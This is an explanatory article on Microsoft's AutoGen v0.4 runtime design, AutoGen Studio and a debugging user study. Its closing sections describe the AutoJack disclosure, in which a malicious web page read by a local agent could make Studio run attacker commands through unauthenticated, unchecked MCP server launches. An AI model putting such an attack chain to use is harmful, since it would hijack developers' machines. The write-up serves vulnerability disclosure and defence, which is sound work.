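# Microsoft's AutoGen v0.4, AutoGen Studio and AutoGenBench

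## What was AutoGen, and why was it rewritten?

AutoGen is an open-source framework from Microsoft Research for writing programs in which several AI agents work on a task together. Microsoft released it in autumn 2023 and replaced it in January 2025 with a complete redesign, version 0.4. The earlier design is usually called v0.2. Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.0 of a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, on 3 April 2026.

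A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program in which such a model chooses actions to carry out a task. Microsoft Research's *AutoGen* (2025) describes agents as extending generative AI models with tools. A tool here is any software the model can call, such as a web browser, a store for notes or a function that looks up a share price. The model writes a request, and the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. A multi-agent team is several agents that work on one task by exchanging messages. They may all use the same model and differ only in their instructions and tools.

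A framework is a library of ready-made parts with a plan for fitting them together. The developer supplies what is specific to the job (the instructions, the tools and the choice of agents), and the framework handles the rest, such as passing messages, calling the model and stopping at the right moment. The functions and classes the developer uses to do this are the framework's API.

Many agents also write and run code, which can install packages or overwrite files. Developers therefore often run this code in a container, an isolated software environment they can start afresh for each run. They usually create containers with Docker.

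### The 2023 design

In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) proposed treating any such program as a conversation. Every agent in their design is "conversable", meaning it can receive a message, react to it and send a reply. They expected this to work for three reasons: chat models can use feedback, the same model behaves differently under different instructions, and splitting up hard tasks makes them easier.

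Two ready-made agents handled most tasks. The assistant agent used a language model to write code or propose tool calls. The user-proxy agent stood in for the human, either asking the person at the keyboard for input or running the assistant's code.

The launch post, Microsoft's *AutoGen*, has a very short example. A few lines of Python create one agent of each kind and start a chat with a request for the year-to-date gains of the ten largest technology companies. The order of events inside such a chat appears in AG2's *Initiate Chat*, a documentation page from a project that carried on the older design. For the ten companies it goes roughly like this:

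1. The user proxy sends the request to the assistant and asks for a reply. No intermediary carries the message; the one agent's code calls the other's directly.
2. The assistant works through a list of reply functions in a fixed order. It checks whether the chat should end or a human should answer, runs any tool calls, executes any code, and only then turns to the language model. A plain request contains no code, so the model gets its turn and writes a script that downloads share prices.
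3. The script goes back to the user proxy, which works through its own list. If no human steps in, it runs the script and returns whatever the script printed.
4. Say a package is missing and the script crashes. The error text becomes the next message, and the assistant's standing instructions tell the model to fix errors and write the code again.
5. When the figures come out, the assistant reports them and adds the word "TERMINATE", which ends the chat.

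One agent acts at a time while the other waits. The conversation needs no "control plane", a separate module to direct the flow, and Wu and colleagues considered this an advantage because the developer has less to write.

For larger teams, AutoGen had a group chat manager, which repeatedly used a language model to pick a speaker, collected that agent's reply and broadcast it to the other agents. In a pilot study on 12 hand-made tasks, a prompt that framed the choice of speaker as role-play often led to a higher success rate and fewer model calls than a prompt about the task alone.

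The early results were encouraging. Wu and colleagues rebuilt a system that answers questions about supply chains with AutoGen, cutting its core code from over 430 lines to 100. They also compared one agent that both wrote code and checked its safety with a pair that split the two jobs. On 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, the pair's F-1 score for spotting unsafe code (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) was 8% higher with GPT-4 and 35% higher with GPT-3.5-turbo. The larger gain with GPT-3.5-turbo suggests that some of the benefit of using multiple agents may come from making up for a weak model.

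These experiments measured how well agents performed tasks and how much code developers had to write, but later complaints were mostly about other things.

### What users complained about

Microsoft's release post, *AutoGen v0.4*, reports that users struggled with architectural constraints, an inefficient API made worse by rapid growth, and limited means of debugging a run or intervening in it. They also asked for reusable components. *New AutoGen Architecture Preview* (jackgerrits, 2024), the team's announcement of the preview, adds that users found it easy to get started but had trouble with debugging and scaling, especially "power users developing production-level applications". Some of those users were using the software beyond its stated purpose, since a note in Microsoft's *Introducing AutoGen Studio* (2024) warns that AutoGen is for prototyping and research and is not ready for production.

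The ten-company task runs into few of these problems in its original form, with two agents and one script. They appear when a developer tries to build something bigger from it.

Suppose the task becomes a daily job, with one agent per company gathering prices and news. No company's figures depend on another's, so all ten agents could work at once, but the group chat manager picks one speaker and waits for the reply before picking the next. If each agent needs 20 seconds, a round takes over three minutes. This is an architectural constraint because no group chat setting removes it. v0.2 had some asynchronous functions, but they did not change the one-speaker rule. A developer who wanted a fixed sequence instead, such as gather, check, then write up, could use a function called `initiate_chats`. Microsoft's *Migration Guide for v0.2 to v0.4* says users often struggled with it when a little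 ordinary Python would have joined the steps.

Tool use shows the API complaint most clearly. A developer who already has a reliable price function would rather have the agent call it instead of writing a new script every morning. In v0.2 that took two agents, one to request the call and one to execute it, and a new two-agent chat for every question from the user. In a group chat, the executing agent had to join the group so that tool calls could reach it, and Microsoft reports "numerous issues" with this, including calls that did not reach the right agent. Customising an agent's behaviour meant inserting a function at a numbered position in the list from step 2 above, and the guide refers to "guessing" the position.

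If one company's gain came out wrong, the developer could check the messages v0.2 printed to the console or use its logging module. But each agent delivered its own messages, so there was no single point at which to record them all or hold one back. jackgerrits gives this as a reason for the redesign, which moves delivery to a central component. A person could also intervene only at the rounds where an agent had been set up to ask. If the run failed at the eighth company, the developer had to export the message history and load it back by hand, because v0.2 had no built-in way to save an agent's state.

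The same arrangements made agents hard to reuse. A developer who moved the price-gathering agent to another team had to move the agent that executed its tool too. Developers also wanted to use agents from other programming languages and frameworks, but v0.2 was designed for Python objects that followed its own conversation rules.

All of this is Microsoft's account of what its users said, from posts that announce a replacement and give no counts. The migration guide is the best evidence because it shows the old and new code side by side, so readers can check most of the faults themselves.

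### The goals, and how to test them

The stated goals vary slightly between announcements. The release post lists "code quality, robustness, generality, and scalability". Three days later, a post on Microsoft's developer blog listed usability in place of generality (Microsoft, 2025). In the earlier preview announcement, Microsoft had promised composability, flexibility, debugging and observability, and scalability. *AutoGen 0.4*, the team's NeurIPS workshop abstract, describes applications that are "event-driven, distributed, scalable, and resilient".

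None of these lists includes "reliability". The nearest words are "robustness" and "resilient", which describe software. Adam Fourney, one of the team's researchers, did speak of reliability in a 2024 talk that appears on the publication page of Wu, Bansal and colleagues' *AutoGen*. He said the goal was to "reliably accomplish long-running complex tasks", which concerns whether the agents finish the job. A program that never crashes can still fail at the job by reporting the wrong gains.

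None of the announcements includes a numerical target for any of the goals, so anyone checking whether v0.4 met those goals has to choose how to measure them.

Observability is how well a developer can see from logs, traces and metrics what a running system did. One could test it by planting a fault, such as making the price function return last year's figure for one company, and giving a developer only the records of the run. The test would measure how often and how quickly the developer finds the agent and the message where the error came in. Checking that every message, model call and tool call appears in the records is a weaker test, because a system can pass it and still produce so much text that the developer struggles to find the error.

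A scalability test would keep the work per agent constant while raising the number of agents, or of simultaneous runs, from ten to a hundred to a thousand, and would record completed tasks per minute, delay per message and memory use. The system scales if throughput grows roughly in proportion to the hardware, which a demonstration of two agents running on two computers would not show.

Measuring reliability requires two tests. The first checks the software by killing one agent's process halfway through a run, or letting the price service time out, and seeing whether the run recovers without losing a message or handling one twice. The second checks the answers by fixing the date, running the ten-company task fifty times in fresh containers, and counting the correct tables. The second result depends heavily on the language model, so a fair comparison of v0.2 with v0.4 has to use the same model,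 instructions and tools for both.

### From the first release to v0.4

AutoGen began as part of FLAML, an open-source library for automated machine learning, and moved to its own repository in October 2023. The launch post for AutoGen Studio, a visual interface for assembling agent teams, followed on 1 December 2023 and is preserved as AG2's *AutoGen Studio* (2023). The launch post for AutoGenBench, a command-line tool that runs agents on standard tests, followed in January 2024 and is preserved as AG2's *AutoGenBench*.

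By then the team already had doubts about AutoGen's architecture. In *AutoGen v0.4*, a Microsoft Research talk, Bansal says the team experimented with other architectures in early 2024 and settled on the actor model, in which independent units keep their own state and interact only through messages. Microsoft explains in an FAQ from the preview period that several of its teams combined ideas from earlier projects and worked internally until October 2024. Microsoft opened the preview for public comment on 2 October, merged it into the main code a week later, and released the full version on 14 January 2025.

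Gagan Bansal and Friederike Niedtner of Microsoft Research's AI Frontiers lab presented the release. The web record of the release post, Microsoft Research's *AutoGen v0.4* (2025), also lists Fourney, Ahmed Awadallah, Saleema Amershi, Victor Dibia, Rafah Hosn and more than a dozen others. The FAQ describes a joint effort by several teams, so the lab should not get all the credit.

Chi Wang, who had worked on AutoGen at AI Frontiers, and Qingyun Wu of Pennsylvania State University were central figures in the first version. They are the project administrators of AG2, according to its package page. AG2's *Overview* dates its split from AutoGen to November 2024. The split left some confusion over package names. Microsoft lost control of `pyautogen`, the package people had used to install AutoGen, after a change of ownership that it says happened without its involvement. Microsoft now publishes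 under names such as `autogen-agentchat`, while the package called `autogen` belongs to AG2.

AG2 at first kept the conversational design and advertised backward compatibility as a reason to choose it over Microsoft's rewrite. Its developers later came to largely agree with Microsoft. They write in the overview that the architecture they inherited made new ideas hard to adopt, and they built a new asynchronous framework, AG2 v1.0. The older design now receives only critical and security fixes, according to AG2's *Release History*. The developers' change of mind is better evidence against the v0.2 architecture than anything in Microsoft's announcements, because they had originally chosen to keep that design.

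## How do agents exchange messages in v0.4, and what did its successor keep?

In v0.2, one agent's code called the next agent's code directly. In v0.4, an agent passes its message to a runtime, the software that creates agents and delivers messages between them. The design follows the actor model, an established way of building programs that do many things at once. An actor stays idle until a message arrives, and can then update its own data, send messages or create more actors. Since actors share no data, two of them cannot overwrite the same value, and an actor works the same way whether a message came from its own computer or another.

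In the release talk, Microsoft's Gagan Bansal argued that this separates how messages travel from how agents handle them. A developer could then move an agent from a laptop to a server without rewriting its message-handling code.

The framework has three layers. Core contains the runtime and the rules for messages. AgentChat builds on Core with ready-made agents and teams. It is the layer closest to v0.2, and according to *AutoGen reimagined* (Niedtner, 2025), the launch post on Microsoft's developer blog, its teams "cover all the capabilities" of the old group chat. Extensions adds connections to particular model providers, tools for running code, and a runtime that spans several processes. AgentChat's teams depend on Core to pass their messages, but a developer who uses only AgentChat may never write a Core message handler.

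### Addresses and handlers

Every agent in Core has an address made of a type and a key. The type, such as `reviewer`, points to a function that builds agents of that kind. The key identifies one agent of that type and usually comes from the data, such as a request number. Microsoft's *Agent Identity and Lifecycle* explains that the application only registers the type, and the runtime builds an agent when the first message for its address arrives.

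A message is a small piece of structured data with no program logic. Agents have handlers, which are functions that run when a message of a certain type arrives. A reviewer agent might have one handler for drafts and another for cancellations.

Microsoft's *Message and Communication* describes two ways for agents to send messages. With direct messaging, the sender gives the recipient's address and can wait for a reply. With publishing, the sender gives a topic and gets no reply. Each topic has a type and a source, and a subscription determines which agents receive messages on it. The usual subscription connects a topic type to an agent type and uses the topic's source as the agent's key.

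### A draft for job 17

Suppose a writer agent drafts product descriptions and a reviewer agent comments on them. The developer registers both agent types and adds two subscriptions. One connects the topic type `drafts` to `reviewer`, and the other connects `comments` to `writer`. The job's identifier is `job_17` because Microsoft does not allow a key to begin with a digit.

1. The program sends a request directly to the writer with the key `job_17`. No such agent exists yet, so the runtime builds one and runs its handler.
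2. The writer gets a text from the language model and publishes it to the topic `drafts` with the source `job_17`. The runtime puts the message in a queue, and the writer carries on without waiting for a review.
3. The runtime takes the draft from the queue and finds the subscription that connects `drafts` to `reviewer`. It copies the source into the key, builds a reviewer for `job_17` and delivers the draft.
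4. The reviewer asks the model for comments and publishes them to `comments`, again with the source `job_17`. It has to publish them, because the runtime throws away anything a handler returns in response to a published message.
5. The other subscription leads back to the writer for `job_17`. This agent already exists and can still have the draft in its memory, so it can revise the text.

Job 18 would get its own writer and reviewer, and the two jobs would not mix. The developer can add a fact-checker with one more subscription to `drafts`, without changing the writer. A misspelled topic can go unnoticed, however. If the writer publishes to `draft`, no subscription matches and, as Microsoft's *Topic and Subscription* explains, no agent receives the message. The runtime never delivers a published message to its sender, which prevents one kind of endless loop, but a writer and a reviewer can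 still answer each other forever unless the developer sets a limit.

The standard runtime runs everything in one process. It takes messages from the queue in order and starts a separate task for each, so ten reviewers can wait for ten model replies at once. This differs from the textbook actor model, in which an actor finishes one message before it starts the next. If a second draft for job 17 arrives while its reviewer is waiting for the model, the two handlers overlap and can change the same memory. Developers who want a reviewer to handle one draft at a time have to enforce that themselves.

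### When the reviewer fails

Now suppose the model provider rejects the reviewer's request and the handler crashes.

If the writer had sent the draft directly and waited for the answer, the error would have appeared in the writer's code at the line where it was waiting. The writer could then have tried again or passed the draft to someone else. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_core._agent_runtime* lists two more errors a direct sender can receive, one for a recipient that cannot handle the message and one for a message the runtime cannot deliver.

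In the example, the writer published the draft, so it receives no error. The runtime logs the error and, by default, continues, but the comments never arrive. Once no messages are left, the runtime counts as idle, and a program waiting for this ends as if job 17 had succeeded. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_core._single_threaded_agent_runtime* includes a setting that changes this behavior. If `ignore_unhandled_exceptions` is off, the runtime raises the error in the main program, but still not in the writer. It also shuts down the queue, which can discard drafts that belong to other jobs.

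Microsoft recommends direct messaging for agents that depend closely on each other, such as an agent and the helper that runs its tools. This includes a writer agent that cannot finish without a review. A developer who prefers to publish messages instead should have the reviewer catch its own errors and publish a message that the review failed.

### Observability

Niedtner lists tracing, scalability and typed interfaces among the features of v0.4 but gives no measurements for any of them. The documentation and source code show what the software does, but not how well it performs under load or how much it helps someone find faults.

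Every message passes through the runtime, which logs its content, sender and receiver, whether it was direct or published, and whether it was being sent or delivered. The runtime also logs handler errors and dropped messages. In the source code, however, it leaves the receiver blank in the structured log when it delivers a published message, and the matching plain-text line gives only the agent's type. Someone running fifty jobs could not tell from those two entries which reviewer got a draft, unless the draft contained the job number.

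OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program did and how long each part took, helps with this. Its basic record is a span, which covers one timed operation and links to the operation that caused it. The runtime's span for a published message includes the topic, and therefore the job number. According to Microsoft's *Open Telemetry*, AutoGen creates spans for both runtimes, for tool calls, and for the creation and running of AgentChat agents. The list doesn't include calls to the language model, so a developer who wants to see the prompt behind a bad review has to record it another way.

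The runtime also lets developers intercept messages with an intervention handler, which is code that receives each message before delivery and can change, log or drop it, according to Microsoft's *autogen_core*. A company could use one to hold back any request to delete files. When a handler drops a message, the sender gets an error only if the message was sent directly rather than published. If the handler crashes on a published message, the runtime logs the error and does not deliver the message. According to a comment in the source code, the publisher should receive this error.

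### Scalability

Microsoft's *Core*, the overview page for this layer, says that developers can build a system locally and "easily move to a distributed system in the cloud". The runtime they start with is described in its source code as unsuitable for "high-throughput or high-concurrency scenarios".

For larger systems, AutoGen has a distributed runtime with a host and one or more workers. Each worker is a process that contains agents. It connects to the host and registers the agent types it supports, and the host passes each message to the right worker. The writer could run in one worker and the reviewer in another, with the same topics and subscriptions as before.

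Microsoft's *Distributed Agent Runtime*, a documentation page for version 0.4.4, warns that the distributed runtime is experimental and that its API may change in ways that break existing programs. Microsoft kept the warning in version 0.7.1, half a year later. In the page's example, two workers on one machine each publish five messages. This shows that messages can cross from one process to another, but not how the runtime would behave with a thousand agents.

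Agents in Python and .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, can also exchange messages through this runtime. Microsoft's *autogen_ext.runtimes.grpc* requires the developer to define every message type they share in protobuf, a format that both languages can read. The .NET side was behind at launch; Niedtner's post listed both languages as supported but also promised a .NET version of v0.4 "soon". The .NET packages in the 2026 README from Microsoft Research cover Core and the distributed runtime but not AgentChat.

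Memory is another limit, because each new job creates new agents. The runtime was meant to move idle ones out of memory and spread them across machines, but this "is not implemented yet", according to Microsoft's page on agent identity. A service that handles ten thousand jobs would therefore build up ten thousand reviewers, unless the developer reuses keys or periodically restarts the runtime.

### Reliability

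Core checks types when messages arrive and when handlers return responses. If a reviewer's handler should return a `Comments` message but returns plain text, the runtime raises an error by default. This catches a common programming mistake early, but it doesn't detect a mistaken review that has the right type. If an agent has no handler for a message, the runtime only writes a line to the log by default.

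Agents and runtimes can also save their state and load it later. Microsoft's *Managing State* shows how to do this for AgentChat agents and teams, which v0.2 users had to do by hand. Microsoft describes the runtime's save function as saving "the state of the entire runtime", but in the source code it saves each existing agent's state and leaves out the queue.

Because of that omission, a process that crashes can lose messages. Suppose the writer publishes its draft, the program saves its state, and the computer loses power before the draft reaches the reviewer. The draft message is lost because the queue existed only in memory. After a restart, the writer's saved state may record the draft as published, leaving the writer waiting for comments that will never arrive. The developer could have the writer publish again after every restart, but then some reviewers would receive the same draft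 twice. An orderly stop also loses messages, since the `stop` command lets the current message finish and discards the rest.

The distributed runtime has the same problem in Python, because its host also keeps messages in memory, according to *AutoGen Services*, a Microsoft design document. The document also describes a host built on Orleans, Microsoft's system for distributed actors, which can keep state in permanent storage, but saving state would not by itself guarantee that a message in transit survives. The single-process runtime would fail the test of being killed halfway through a run if any message were still in the queue.

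### What Microsoft kept in Agent Framework

Microsoft announced a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, in October 2025, less than nine months after v0.4. It comes from the core AutoGen team and the team behind Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's other kit for building AI into business software. In the announcement, Microsoft (2025) rated AutoGen's readiness for large companies as "Minimal". That rating is hard to reconcile with the launch claims about robustness and scalability, though Microsoft was also promoting a new product in the post.

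Microsoft's guide for moving from AutoGen to the new framework describes Core as too complex for most users and AgentChat's teams as limiting for complex behaviour. Developers who needed more than AgentChat offered had to learn a second way of programming.

Agent Framework replaces both with a single structure called a workflow, a graph whose nodes can be agents, ordinary functions or smaller workflows. Messages move only along connections the developer defines, and each connection carries a declared type of data. For job 17, the developer would connect the writer to the reviewer and the reviewer back to the writer. Anyone reading the code could see where a draft goes, and there would be no topic name to misspell. However, adding a fact-checker would mean changing the graph. AutoGen's experimental GraphFlow feature already arranged agents in a graph, but it broadcast every message to all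 of them and used the connections only to decide which agent acted next.

Agent Framework also moves memory out of the agents. An AutoGen assistant keeps its own conversation history, as an actor would. An agent in Agent Framework starts each call without any history unless the developer passes it a session, an object that holds the history. Microsoft attributes the change to a problem with parallel tool calls. When one AutoGen agent uses another as a tool, developers have to switch off parallel calls, because two calls could reach the same agent at once and interfere with each other. Agents without their own memory do not have this problem.

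The biggest difference for reliability is checkpointing. A workflow runs in rounds called supersteps, and the framework can save a checkpoint at the end of each one. The checkpoint includes the state of every node, the data they share, the position in the workflow and any undelivered messages. After a power cut, job 17 could resume from the last checkpoint with its draft still in the queue. Work done since that checkpoint would run again, so a reviewer that emails its comments might email them twice. Microsoft lists long workflows that must not lose progress after a failure as a main use. *What's new in Microsoft Agent Framework* (Taylor, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Python package for connecting agents to user interfaces had also gained checkpointing and resumption.

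The guide slightly understates what AutoGen could do. In it, Microsoft writes that saving a team's progress requires outside code, but its AutoGen documentation shows built-in functions for saving and loading teams. AutoGen did lack automatic saving that included messages in transit. Microsoft also lists middleware, code that runs before and after an agent's work or a tool call, as missing from AutoGen, although intervention handlers did part of that job for messages.

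In Agent Framework, developers still give an agent a model, instructions and tools, and agents still run asynchronously. The framework also kept group chats and the manager-led pattern from Magentic-One, a Microsoft agent team. It kept OpenTelemetry too, with an easier setup and records that cover whole workflows.

The successor did not at first keep the distributed runtime. In the migration guide, Microsoft describes the new framework as focused on a single process, with distributed execution "planned". Agents in separate programs can instead communicate through A2A, an open protocol for messages between agents from different frameworks. Microsoft thus gave recovery after a crash priority over running agents across many machines. This suggests that AutoGen's users needed crash recovery more urgently, although Microsoft gives no figures on how many of them ran the distributed version.

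### AutoGen's status

Microsoft put AutoGen into maintenance when it announced the successor. It told VentureBeat that AutoGen and Semantic Kernel would get no new features but would "continue to receive bug fixes, security patches and stability updates". It also said it planned no changes that would break existing programs. The last version in *AutoGen Core*, a list of that package's releases, is 0.7.5, released on 30 September 2025, the day before the announcement.

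By 2026 the commitment had weakened. In the README, Microsoft Research describes AutoGen as "community managed going forward" and warns that responses to questions may be limited. The project still accepts bug fixes, security patches and documentation improvements, but the README does not include Microsoft's earlier promise to supply them. Microsoft Research directs new users to Agent Framework and encourages existing users to migrate.

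## What does AutoGen Studio do, and is it safe to run?

AutoGen Studio is a web application for building and testing agent teams without writing the code that connects them. A developer installs it as a Python package, starts it with one command and opens it in a browser. By default it runs on the developer's own computer and accepts connections only from there.

Microsoft has built two versions of AutoGen Studio. The first ran on v0.2, and Dibia, Chen and colleagues (2024) described it in a paper also titled *AutoGen Studio*. The second runs on v0.4's AgentChat layer and is the one developers get today.

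### Building a team

Suppose a developer wants to try the writer and reviewer from job 17 in Studio before writing any message handlers. With the current version, which Microsoft's *Usage* covers, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The developer supplies an API key, the password for a model provider's service. Studio can read it from the computer's settings or from the team's own configuration. The computer's settings are safer, because a key stored there cannot leak when the developer shares the team.
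2. In the Team Builder, the developer creates a new team. Studio draws one box for the team and a connected box for each agent, next to a library of parts.
3. The developer drags a model onto each agent and writes the agent's instructions. The reviewer might also get a tool that looks up product specifications.
4. The team needs a rule for stopping. One ready-made rule ends the run when a message contains a chosen word, such as "TERMINATE", but a reviewer that never approves a draft would never write it.
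5. When the developer saves the team, Studio checks the configuration for errors such as a wrong component name. A test button sends the model a simple question and shows the reply. Microsoft added both checks in *autogenstudio-v0.4.2*. They catch faulty settings but not poor instructions.
6. In the Playground, the developer gives the team a product to describe. Messages appear as the agents send them, and a diagram shows how control passes between agents. Studio also displays tool calls, the results of any code, the number of turns and the number of tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers usually charge.
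7. If the reviewer starts asking for something silly, the developer can pause or stop the run. Otherwise the developer exports the finished team as a JSON file.

JSON is a plain-text format for structured data. The exported file contains the agents, their instructions, models and tools, and the stopping rule. It also includes default settings the developer never changed. In Microsoft's example, a developer chooses little more than a name and a model for a single agent, but the file still has a full set of instructions, including one to reply with "TERMINATE" when the task is done. One of these defaults might explain an agent's puzzling behaviour.

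A Python program can load the file to run a team built in Studio, and a developer can build a team in Python, export it and paste it into Studio. Microsoft introduced this shared format in *autogenstudio-v0.4.1* so that a team that works in one would also work in the other. Developers can also run an exported team in a Docker container or as a web service that other programs call.

### "No-code" and "low-code"

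Microsoft has called AutoGen Studio both "no-code" and "low-code". The subtitle of the paper by Dibia and colleagues has "no-code", but in its launch post from the same year Microsoft used "low-code" and promised "little to no coding required". The current documentation also uses "low-code", while Microsoft's 2026 README for AutoGen describes Studio as a "no-code GUI" (graphical user interface).

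Whether AutoGen Studio requires code depends on the job. A developer can assemble a team of agents from existing parts without code, by writing instructions in ordinary English, dragging components and filling in forms. Making a new tool takes programming. For example, if a reviewer agent has to check drafts against a company's own product database, someone has to write the Python function that searches it. The 2024 version could generate a tool from a description, but the user still had to judge whether the code was right. Putting an exported team into another application also takes a few lines of Python, and installing Studio requires a command line.

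Microsoft noticed early on that Studio was attracting people with "limited programming skills" who could install software and wanted to test ideas quickly. It based this on comments on GitHub, Discord and YouTube, not on a survey. These users could build a lot from the supplied parts but would need help to create a new tool.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting agents to outside tools, such as one for browsing files, reduces that need somewhat. Microsoft (2025) added built-in support for it to AutoGen in February 2025. The tools come from an MCP server, a separate program that carries out the agent's requests. An MCP server can run on the developer's own computer, where another program has to start it by running a command.

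### What the rebuild changed

In the 2024 version, developers worked with v0.2's assistant, user proxy and group chat. They could let the agents converse until a stopping condition was met, or run them in a fixed order, with each agent passing a summary to the next.

The main debugging aid was a profiler, which showed each agent's messages, tokens, cost in dollars, and successful and failed tool calls after a run. In one example from Dibia and colleagues, a team of agents made a four-page children's book about the weather in Seattle. The profiler showed that the group chat manager used 12,912 tokens and cost about 15 cents, more than either the agent that wrote the text or the one that made the pictures. A developer might then try the fixed order instead.

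Microsoft listed six new capabilities when it released the v0.4 version, but some were not entirely new. Dibia and colleagues had already described messages streaming to the screen during a run, a drag-and-drop builder, workflows with a human in the loop and a gallery of reusable parts. In v0.4, the live updates came from asynchronous messages, and the gallery could include third-party collections.

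The clearest additions were the message-flow diagram and control over a run in progress. A developer could pause the agents, redirect them or change the team's members, and then resume. Microsoft's current guide lists turns and tokens among the Playground's measurements, but not the dollar costs that the old profiler showed.

### Downloads and complaints

Dibia and colleagues reported over 200,000 installs in five months and more than 135 GitHub issues (public bug reports and feature requests). To sort the issues, they used a model to convert each text into numbers, grouped similar ones, and used GPT-4 to name each group from ten samples. They chose eight groups in advance, so that number doesn't show how many kinds of problem users had.

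The largest group, with 27 issues, concerned API keys, model settings and connections to local servers. Another 21 were about running code, group chat, and skills (the old name for tools) that did not update. Many users were apparently still trying to get their agents to run at all.

The issues led to three changes:

- Users had trouble saving and reusing components, so the team added a database.
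- Users found components hard to write, so the team added a code editor and the tool generator.
- Users were frustrated when a component failed in the middle of a full test, so the team added test buttons for components and workflows.

The team used this experience to draw up four design principles for such tools. Users should be able to define parts separately and then combine them, and should have good tools for understanding what agents do, an easy way to export and deploy the result, and ways to collaborate and share. The complaints about saving and reusing components give the first principle some support. But Dibia and colleagues did not compare Studio with a tool built on other principles, so they cannot show that these four produce better results.

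Installs and issues also don't show that Studio helps anyone debug. Total downloads had passed 1.15 million by June 2026, according to pepy.tech's *autogenstudio*, but the tracker's charts include automated traffic. An install may come from an automated system that sets up the same software every night, and a person who installs Studio may give up after ten minutes. Issues come from people who ran into trouble and reported it. Dibia and colleagues call debugging tools a "critical request", yet none of the eight group names refers to debugging.

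The paper's only worked example of debugging follows an invented user, Jack, a junior engineer who is making children's books with Studio. He sees from the agents' messages that the pages are too short. Longer instructions barely help, so he splits the work among four agents, which solves the problem. The example shows how the designers expected people to use Studio, but because they invented it, it can't reveal problems they didn't foresee.

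### A user study of a different debugger

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on debugging. Several of the researchers had also worked on Studio, but they tested AGDebugger, a separate research tool built on AutoGen.

Epperson and colleagues first interviewed five Microsoft developers who had used AutoGen, two of them core contributors. The developers usually printed every message to the console and read the file afterwards, and a single task could produce a hundred messages or more. To test a change, they had to restart the run, wait for the agents to reach the point where the error had occurred, and hope it happened again. The researchers discussed the 2024 version of Studio among existing tools, and noted that these tools did not let developers pause, rewind or edit a run.

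AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each message. A developer can go back to an earlier message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there. For example, if an agent asked for too much at once, the developer can shorten the request and see whether the next agent can handle it. The restored state is only approximate. For a browsing agent, the tool saves the page's address and the position on the page, but not the page's full state. It also cannot take back an email that an agent has sent.

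The study used two failed runs by Magentic-One, Microsoft's five-agent team. One task was to find how many times the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had been at bat that season. The agents exchanged 71 messages and gave a wrong answer.

In the first part, six participants had 15 minutes to look for the errors in each of the two runs. They used the full tool for one run and, for the other, a reduced version without resets or the visual overview of the conversation. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but participants described the errors equally well with both. They spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit, so the volume of text remained a problem even with better controls.

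In the second part, eight new participants received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. Two succeeded, both of whom had edited messages near the start of the run. Later edits often seemed to have no effect, perhaps because the model was still following the earlier messages. The eight participants made 24 edits, and 14 of these added more specific instructions, such as telling the browsing agent to sort a table before reading the first row. They rated the ability to reset at 4.9 out of 5.

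This is a small study, and its results are mixed. All 14 participants were graduate students or research scientists from Microsoft, and they worked on only two tasks. The second part had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the two successes depended on the tool. A single corrected run may also be luck, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. Epperson and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and suggest repeating an edit several times. They also think 30 minutes may have been too short.

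The study is useful mainly for showing what Studio may lack. Participants most valued being able to go back and change a message. The rebuilt Studio can pause and redirect a run, but Microsoft's feature list does not include returning to an earlier message. The comparison in the first part also gives some reason to doubt that richer controls help people find errors faster or more accurately, even when people like them.

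### AutoJack

On 18 June 2026 Microsoft disclosed an attack on Studio that its security researchers had found and named AutoJack. If an agent on the same computer opened a malicious web page, the page could make Studio run the attacker's commands with Studio's own permissions. Nobody had to click on anything or enter a password. In the researchers' demonstration, an agent for summarising web pages opened a page they had prepared, and a calculator program started on the developer's screen.

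The attack combined three weaknesses in the part of Studio that handled MCP servers:

- **Misplaced trust in local connections.** Studio accepted connections from its own computer. This keeps out a website that a person visits in an ordinary browser, but a page opened by a local agent could get through.
- **Missing authentication.** Studio's login check skipped MCP connections because its designers expected the MCP code to do its own check. The MCP code never did, so turning on a login gave no protection here.
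- **Unchecked commands.** Studio has to run a command to start a local MCP server. It ran whatever command it received, without checking that the program was an MCP server.

Microsoft describes each of these as a reasonable shortcut in a research prototype. That seems generous for the third, but the researchers were mainly concerned about the combination, which they expect to see in other developer tools. Many of these tools rely on the assumption that anything on the same computer can be trusted. An agent that reads pages written by strangers breaks this assumption, even if the agent works as intended.

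The maintainers had fixed the source code before the disclosure, on 11 March 2026 according to AutoGen's change log. Studio now stores the command's details on the server instead of accepting them with the connection, rejects unrecognised sessions, and applies the normal login check to MCP. Microsoft also advises developers of similar software to allow only pre-approved programs to run as MCP servers, but it does not list this restriction among the changes to Studio. Two weeks after the fix, the maintainers limited Studio to loading components from trusted sources. This matters for shared teams and galleries because a component's JSON specifies the code that Studio should load.

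### Which versions were affected?

Most people install Studio from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository for Python software. Microsoft stated that the vulnerable part "was never included" in a PyPI release and that only developers who built Studio from its source code were exposed. Microsoft inspected version 0.4.2.2, the current stable release, and found no MCP code.

The Hacker News, a security news site, found the flaw in two pre-release builds on PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. Microsoft's statement is therefore true of the stable releases but wrong as worded. Few users probably installed either build, because the standard installer ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one. Neither was among the eight most downloaded versions on pepy.tech in the months around the disclosure, and the eighth had under 2% of downloads. Microsoft reported no attacks outside its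 own research.

The Hacker News found no corrected package on PyPI for people who had installed a pre-release, and neither pre-release build had been withdrawn. On 20 June, pepy.tech still listed 0.4.3.dev2, from July 2025, as the newest version. There is no sign of a corrected package after that, since in August the newest change in Studio's source folder was still the one from 25 March. Users who don't need the MCP features can use 0.4.2.2, but getting those features with the fix requires building Studio from the current source.

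### Running Studio today

The team has warned since 2024 that Studio is not ready for production. It now calls Studio a research prototype that lacks, among other things, rigorous tests against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and controls that limit a model to the data its user is allowed to see. Developers who want to offer agents to customers or colleagues are supposed to build their own application with the framework and add the security themselves. Studio is unlikely to gain these protections later because AutoGen is in maintenance.

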